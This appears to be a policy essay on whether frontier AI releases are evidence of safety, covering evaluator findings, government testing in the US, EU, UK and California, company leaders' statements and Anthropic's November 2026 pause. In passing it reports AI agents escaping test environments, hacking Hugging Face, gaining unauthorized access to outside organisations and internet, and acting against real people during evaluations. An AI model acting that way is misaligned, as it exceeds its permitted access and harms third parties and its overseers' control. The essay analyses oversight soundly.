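In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023. They identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might count as a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

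The researchers then looked for a public response from the company to each of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company described a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said explicitly that it was responding to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86%.

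Companies may not have ignored those 154 findings. They might have fixed a problem without announcing it, described the fix without crediting the evaluator, or had a good reason to think the finding was wrong. If they quietly acted on half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. As a rough illustration, suppose these rates were also the chances that a developer would hold back a dangerous model once it knew of the danger. With attention and competence both at 90%, a release would then lower an outsider's estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to 18% at the lower response rate, and to 12% at the higher one. The study leaves a wide range of possibilities, which companies could narrow with little effort by publishing their responses.

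Companies sometimes change their plans because of a check. Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and released a model of that class more widely only after developing new safeguards, according to Hart's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model Claude Fable*. In the November release, organisations still had to apply for the version with looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI delayed Astra when it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Cotra notes that after this year's incidents both companies reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, to improve safety.

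The companies lost time or customers by making these decisions, which is real evidence of responsiveness. But they seem to have acted mainly on their own tests and incidents, which the Belfer study doesn't cover. They may take a problem more seriously when they find it themselves or it has already embarrassed them. Outside reviewers have had some influence on what companies write. METR (2026) reviewed one version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models in February and a revised version in March, and expected the company to update the public report to match.

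Casper and his colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented influence on policy, and only one led to binding action. They compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that evaluators need formal arrangements to get access, obtain a response from the company and verify that it has fixed the problem.

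## Do governments check frontier AI for themselves?

Unlike private evaluators such as METR, a government can stop a release. Someone who says "the government would have stopped it" assumes that officials examined the model and had the legal power and the will to act on what they found. How far these assumptions hold depends on the jurisdiction.

| | What officials test themselves | What they get from developers | Power to stop a release |
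|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark | Early access to models, voluntary on paper | No licensing law, but the government has used export controls |
| California | Little so far | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents | None |
| European Union | Any general-purpose model, but with a small staff | Documents on demand | Can restrict or recall a model |
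| United Kingdom | Hacking and other dangerous abilities | Access to models, if the developer agrees | None for the institute that does the testing |

### The United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* points out that the arrangement closely resembles a mandatory Biden-era one that his administration revoked in January 2025.

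Under the order, officials measure models' hacking abilities on a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order says it doesn't authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes. The legal site Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed one anyway without a statute, and the order cites none.

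Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive American technology. On 12 June it told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic presumably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign.

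Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that technology reaches people who aren't supposed to have it. Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

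This is strong evidence that the US government will sometimes interfere with a leading AI company, but weaker evidence that it does so for good reasons. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, recounts Anthropic's claim that it had tested the model with officials, who assured the company that the model was safe. Cato adds that officials justified the controls with verbal evidence, and that nobody reported an expert-led evaluation. If Anthropic's account is right, the government cleared a model and then blocked it. Either officials learned something new in between, or one of the decisions was badly founded. Anyone reassured by the initial approval would have had to reconsider on 12 June.

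Later that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did this under pressure from the administration and said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default". The news site PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan served under a president of the other party, but his complaint about expertise is consistent with what Cato says about the June controls.

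The administration finished its voluntary framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to get it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.

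It makes sense to keep a hacking benchmark secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, but that reason hardly applies to the framework's basic rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. So when a new model comes out, the public can't tell whether the government tested it.

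Critics with different politics describe the result as licensing. Cato calls it "a licensing system in disguise", and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The critics have a point, because a developer that has seen a rival lose its two best models for more than two weeks will probably hesitate to refuse the government early access. Officials may therefore see more models than the word "voluntary" implies, which is mildly reassuring. But an ordinary licence has published criteria, and outsiders can find out who holds one. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear",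 in a statement that EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require anyone in the state government to approve a model. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

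In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach. They argue that because AI changes so fast, a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The companies also have much of the technical knowledge. So the state lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify what they say. The disclosures should help lawmakers write better rules later.

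So far California has trusted developers' claims more than it has verified them. Ziosi and colleagues say the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These are large gaps, since a state that can't evaluate a model has to rely on the developer's tests. The law resembles delegated certification in aviation, except that a new airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator has certified it. Experts are also scarce. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the incident reports.

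Some critics think that disclosure leaves too much to the companies. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI says that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". He wants mandatory incident reporting backed by the power to investigate, and more information about how companies use their models internally. California requires some form of incident reporting, but companies can report only the incidents they notice. Anthropic, for example, went months without noticing that its bioweapon filters were off for contractors.

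A law like SB 53 lets outsiders compare what a company promised in its published framework with what it did, and the penalty for false statements makes the company's documents somewhat more credible. The law does less about statements that are true but misleading, such as Anthropic's public wording in August about how much AI had sped up its research.

### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan 2026). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that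 "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This was the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026).

The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The FAA had more staff than that for supervising Boeing alone.

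The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose "systemic risk", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says the requests went to more than 30 companies and gives the date as 1 September. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, who may tell it things that are missing from a developer's documents.

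The office also questioned two of the companies about incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had first looked at documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. This is how a regulator that doesn't simply accept the developer's account should behave. But legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, so the companies may be able to resist if the office does more than ask questions.

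The office also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission also had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's first Mythos model. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed an agreement on 1 June, when the model had been out since April.

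Martino Lena makes a deeper criticism, that the office enforces rules whose key terms the developers still define. Most of the enforcement runs through a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign it must justify the level of risk they accept, but they have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a good justification. Martino Lena takes two examples from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In tests of dangerous abilities, the model sometimes refused to do the task, and OpenAI cautiously counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done it. OpenAI was much less cautious when it found that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on it being well aligned. Both choices are judgements about which errors to risk, and better measurement wouldn't settle them.

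Martino Lena doesn't want regulators to set fixed safety standards, because the technology changes too quickly. Instead, the office would publish a list of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise, and every developer would have to explain what it decided at each one. Outsiders could then see which company was unusually lax. This would take few resources and would address the shared-standard premise more directly than any further test. It wouldn't help much if the developer's stated facts were wrong, and the office would then need to use its power to run evaluations.

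### The United Kingdom

Britain does the most visible government testing. On 1 December, its AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a government department, published the results of its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy. The test is a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that earlier versions contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one had none.

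The institute spent five months building the network with help from a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

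Ordinary users would find these results harder to reproduce. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), makes clear that OpenAI's hacking safeguards were switched off for the test. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Even so, a public body ran its own test, and the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking, which earlier models had not reached. It's hard to find a better example of a government checking for itself. However, the test can't show how much further the models' abilities go, because the models have already beaten it.

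The institute has no power to make developers give it access to their models, or to stop a release because of what it finds. Anthropic counts the institute among its outside testers, but Martino Lena reports that the company didn't give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

AISI's own tests have gone wrong too. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, tightened its controls and resumed most of its work at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Pausing was responsible, but it meant that for several weeks nobody could assume that Britain was running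 its most demanding hacking tests on new models.

### Proposals for stronger checks

Australia has proposed mandatory evaluations of frontier models, which its government had a particular reason to want after the Medicare breach. US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

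Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested it in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business because the law requires nearly all of them to join. An AI body that companies could leave at will would be much weaker.

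Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as agreed measurement standards and a duty to fix what the tests reveal. Bogen pointed to disappointing experience with third-party checks in finance and aviation. A standards body run by the leading developers might also build their shared blind spots into a common test. Elon Musk has suggested that rivals test each other's models before release. That would give the testers a motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

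OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. That would remove one weakness of METR's position at Anthropic, where the company can end the arrangement. But the evaluators still couldn't make a company withdraw a model. Congress would have to give somebody that power as well.

### What a government's silence tells an outsider

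When the US government doesn't object to a new model's release, that is some evidence that the model's hacking ability is not too dangerous, because officials have shown that they will intervene. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely they are to block dangerous models than safe ones. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's hacking ability makes it too dangerous to release. If the government would block 30% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, the lack of an objection lowers that chance to about 16%. If it would block 30% of both, the chance stays at 20%. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. They also have no public reason to think the government would notice a danger from biology or misalignment, since the order's benchmark measures hacking.

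The lack of an objection from California is no evidence that a model's risk is acceptable, because nobody there has to consider whether the model should be released. The evidence is in the documents that the law makes companies publish. In the EU, the lack of an objection could become informative if the AI Office regularly runs its own evaluations and publishes some of them. For now, it may only mean that the 36 people who would evaluate the model haven't done so yet.

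In Britain, the institute may even have found a bad result that it has not yet published. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and the institute published its findings on 1 December. For roughly two weeks, anyone reassured by the lack of a British warning was wrong about what the testers had found. OpenAI's own rating was a better guide, because the company had called the model "Critical" at launch.

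Several governments may raise no objection to a model without each having tested it. Each may assume that another has done so, and the American framework might prevent a developer from showing the model to other governments. A model can therefore go on sale in California, France and Britain after only one government, or none, has tested it.

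## Why do AI companies go ahead, and who accepts the risk?

Few governments both test frontier models and have the power to stop a release, so the developer usually decides. Someone who infers safety from a release is assuming that the developer would have stopped if its checks had gone badly. Some of what the people who run these companies have said about the danger, and about why they build anyway, is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

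### What the heads of the companies say

In September 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk of xAI said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with an estimate of a 10% or 20% chance that AI ends humanity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to give a number in July 2025, because it would imply a precision that isn't there, but he called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct.

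These statements don't all describe the same outcome, since "really badly" could include outcomes short of extinction. The numbers are also personal guesses about AI in general, not about any one model. Still, nobody can reasonably infer from these companies' conduct that their leaders think the danger is negligible, because several have said the opposite.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the fullest account of why he builds anyway. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build, rather than being fixed like the odds in a dice roll, and that with the right choices it can be "very small". He expects great benefits in medicine, science and reducing poverty. He also intends Anthropic to make other companies safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy its safety techniques once it publishes them, and they have to compete with it for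 staff who care about safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says the companies then become much more interested in those practices.

He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) is harsher in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also race to the top, and that it draws its rivals into both races. That is a bad deal if, as Mowshowitz thinks, even the best safety practices available are badly inadequate.

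Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states will develop it first, and his belief that it can be built safely. He writes of that belief, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

This is the responsiveness premise in the form of a promise, but the condition for stopping is hard to meet. Someone can believe that safe AI is possible and also that there is a 25% chance of failing to achieve it, so on this wording a high risk isn't enough to make Anthropic stop. Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one company would only "change who the front-runner is" (quoted second-hand in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), an argument that would apply however dangerous the technology was.

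The other leaders give similar reasons. *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman has presented the AI race as one between democracies and authoritarians. Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the structure of proteins, can point to benefits that already exist. He is also trying to shape the rules, and Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that other AI leaders have endorsed his proposal for a standards body. Musk said in 2025 that he would rather take part than watch.

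Which of these reasons drives the decision matters a lot to an outsider. A company that builds AI for the benefits has a reason to stop when the danger outweighs them, but one that builds AI to keep somebody worse from building it first has much less reason to stop. Bad test results might even make that company hurry, because the more dangerous the technology is, the more it matters who controls it.

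### Warnings to investors

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to describe its risks in a prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that prospectus. In the first, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its rate of development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. It kept that admission in the version of 10 November, where it also said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic also warned in the filing that as Claude does more of the work, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes" that people may then find hard to understand or control.

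Warnings about what may happen are usually weak evidence. Shareholders can sue over a risk that the company failed to mention, so lawyers mention nearly everything. The change of 2 November is better evidence because it concerns the past. (American law can treat a company as misleading investors if it presents as merely possible something that has already happened.)

The admission also weakens the responsiveness premise, since a company can't respond in time to an acceleration it notices only afterwards. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by letting the company act on what it expects from future models, as it did on 10 November. But Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing didn't name those models or give the size or timing of the speed-up it expects. Outsiders therefore know that the company crossed its own threshold but can't judge the forecast behind that decision.

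### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people don't believe that the leaders mean what they say. They think talk of extinction advertises a product so powerful that it might end the world, and draws attention away from more ordinary harms. If they are right, the warnings are weak evidence about the danger, and the companies' decision to keep building shows what their leaders really think.

There is some evidence for this. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% as the market opened when Amodei announced in November 2026 that the company was delaying its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Altman said in September that OpenAI's shift towards safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*).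 Confidence in a company's product is valuable to the company.

But marketing alone is a poor explanation for these companies' warnings. People warned about advanced AI long before any of the companies existed, and academics with no financial stake give similar warnings. If fear sold products, we would expect other technology companies to have used it too, but several of their leaders have played down the danger. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company has gained enormously from the AI boom, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that such fears were "more hysterical" than valid. Altman's public statements also became more optimistic as OpenAI grew, which would be surprising if he were using fear to sell its products.

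Slowing down costs money, too. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' promises to slow down worried some of their business customers. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that suggested it only wanted to win the race, such as a $500 billion deal for computing power. Calvin thought Anthropic's staff would have condemned OpenAI for doing the same. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, says that Amodei replied with nine decisions that had hurt the company. One was waiting until June to release a Mythos-class model to the public, though Anthropic had finished training it by February. Constantin (2026) also reports the four-month wait in *I take responsibility*. Four months is a long time in this industry, so the delay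 probably wasn't for publicity.

The leaders probably mean most of what they say in their warnings and also know that the warnings can help them. Whether or not they are sincere, their going ahead doesn't show that somebody checked the risk and found it acceptable to everyone. If the warnings were entirely insincere, they would be no evidence of danger, but they would show that the companies are willing to mislead the public about safety, which would make their decisions to release harder to trust. If the warnings are sincere, the leaders are going ahead with something they believe could kill a great many people.

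### The November 2026 pause

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the essay containing the promise to stop. In it, he also disclosed that Anthropic had held back in three ways, which news reports often treated as one.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were below the standard that more capable models need |
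| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | While it tested the model further | It wanted stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | It wanted better security and alignment |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. By security, Amodei mainly meant protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would have to steal to run a copy. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei said the training delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

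Anthropic kept selling its existing models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). These included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had launched three weeks earlier (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). It also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay (TechCrunch report, reposted in Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*).

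The pause on releases is better evidence for the responsiveness premise than the six-week training delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying that the company had pushed back some launches because of its classifiers. Anthropic had run a check, found a problem and changed its plans, as a responsive developer should. Amodei said the training delay was proactive and no incident had prompted it.

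OpenAI responded with an essay on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, to be adjusted as safety improved. They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than do so at the expense of people's control over their own future, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had paused its own training in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also described a pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position. Both companies have now halted some work for safety reasons, although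 OpenAI did so after something had gone wrong.

Critics thought Anthropic's training delay was too small to matter much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international slowdown. By the group's model, the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the research carries on. (The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.)

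Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland expects that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay that milestone by about two months. These forecasts are highly uncertain, but the effect of the six-week delay would be small even if they were far off.

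*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei, by contrast, as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei is considering how much the delay disadvantages Anthropic and Lifland is considering how much time it gives everybody else. A decision can set a company back enough to show that it is sincere and still do little to make the public safer.

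A stop should also change how outsiders judge the company's earlier releases. The outsider in the earlier example can't tell whether a developer is careful and would release 20% of dangerous models, or is under pressure and would release 80%. They find the two equally plausible, so they see a 12% chance that a model it has released is dangerous. The careful developer holds back 20% of all its models and the one under pressure holds back 8%, so a single stop is two and a half times as likely from the careful developer. After seeing one, the outsider should be 71% confident that the developer is careful, and the chance that an earlier release was dangerous falls slightly, from 12% to 9%.

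Other details of the pause are reasons to doubt the inference. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to 第一财经. Most were probably minor, but many must have been there while the company trained and used its earlier models. Anyone who took the decision to go ahead with those models as a sign that somebody had checked the company's security would have been at least partly wrong. Similarly, the launch of Fable 5.2 on 9 November might have suggested that Anthropic's safeguards were keeping up with its research. They may have been good enough for that model, but by the end of the month the company had said they weren't good enough for the next ones.

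None of this satisfied Anthropic's fiercest critics. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

### Whose losses count?

Even a perfectly responsive company stops only when the risk is unacceptable to the company. The shared-standard premise can still fail because the company may accept more risk than the public would, and simple arithmetic shows how large that difference can be.

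Suppose a release would be worth $50 billion to a firm and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The firm has $1 trillion in total, so it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is 1% of that, or $10 billion, and it comes out $40 billion ahead on average. Society's expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. If the firm's profit were the only benefit, society would be $50 billion worse off on average.

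The firm would go ahead at any risk below 5%, since 5% of $1 trillion is $50 billion. Society would want it to stop at 0.5%. If the risk were between those figures, a rational firm that measured it perfectly would still release something that the public should reject. An outsider who saw the release could conclude only that the firm estimated the risk to be below 5%.

Making the firm liable for all the harm it causes wouldn't solve this, because a court can't collect money the firm doesn't have. Amodei himself says that liability isn't enough to ensure safety and that regulation is needed too. Mowshowitz quotes this passage and agrees with it.

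The example leaves out everyone else's gains, which could be very large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while consumers got nearly all the rest. If AI were similar, a release worth $50 billion to the firm would be worth over $2 trillion to society, and a 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm would be worth accepting. By this reasoning, companies may often be too cautious with ordinary products.

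That reply is weaker for frontier AI than for most products. When a rival is only a few months behind, people would soon get much of the benefit anyway, so a delay costs them less than the full $2 trillion. No sum of money adequately represents a disaster that kills everyone. The people who gain may also not be the ones who lose. A firm's decision to release reflects its own gains and losses, and the balance for the public could be better or worse.

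### Can we read acceptable risk from what people tolerate?

One defense of the shared-standard premise is that society shows which risks it accepts by living with them. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, developed this idea in his 1969 *Science* paper, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies. An analyst could therefore use accident statistics and economic data to find out what balance people accept, an approach now called revealed preference.

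Starr compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as driving, flying, hunting and skiing with the benefits they brought. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great when they choose them (as skiers do) as when somebody else imposes them (as with electric power). He also found that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People seemed to judge whether a risk was too great by comparing it with the risk of dying from disease.

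According to Khlaaf and Myers West in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Starr later proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone, spread evenly over 20 years, is about 0.5% a year for each person, or roughly 50 times Starr's limit. But under his cube rule, AI would justify that risk if it were just under four times as beneficial as nuclear power. The rule is hard to take seriously because a fairly small increase in the estimated benefits can justify a much greater risk.

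Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues criticised Starr's approach in their 1978 paper *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* They objected that past behaviour reveals what people want only if people knew the risks and had real alternatives, and many workers and consumers had neither that knowledge nor those alternatives. The method also assumes that whatever society has ended up with is roughly right, even if values have changed since, and it does little to show whether the people who bear a risk are the ones who benefit.

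They then directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and their spouses to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants generally considered current risks too high, which we wouldn't expect if society had already found an acceptable balance. Current risks also had little systematic relationship to benefits. But when asked what level of risk would be acceptable, participants allowed more risk where the benefit was greater, so Starr was partly right. They also cared about whether a risk was familiar, controllable and likely to kill many people at once.

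The group was small and unrepresentative, and people can easily demand more safety in a survey than they would pay for. Even so, the study is good evidence that people can live with a risk without accepting it.

Revealed preference works especially badly for AI. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot is just as exposed to a global catastrophe as someone who uses one all day, so using one doesn't show that a person accepts the risk. By Starr's reasoning, the risk is involuntary, and people should demand a standard about 1,000 times as strict as the one for skiing.

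It also matters whether people would die one at a time or all at once. If a technology killed one person in 10,000 each year, the toll would be terrible, but humanity would survive. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 that everybody dies gives each person the same risk, but if that happened, nobody would be left to recover or learn from it.

Starr didn't think engineers should decide what risk was acceptable. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he believed that in a democracy, technologists should only quantify the risks, and public officials should then decide whether to accept them, taking into account what people value. He thought technical experts made such decisions themselves in autocratic societies.

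### Limits with numbers, and frameworks without them

Some dangerous industries have written down how much risk is too much. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that people living near a nuclear plant should have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no higher than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Americans then had roughly a 5-in-10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident, so the goal came to about 5 in 10 million a year. It was a policy goal rather than a requirement for each plant, but anyone could read it and object to it.

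In aviation, a failure that would cause a catastrophe should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this figure on the accident record at the time. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. If an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures, each has to happen less than once in a billion hours to keep the total at that rate.

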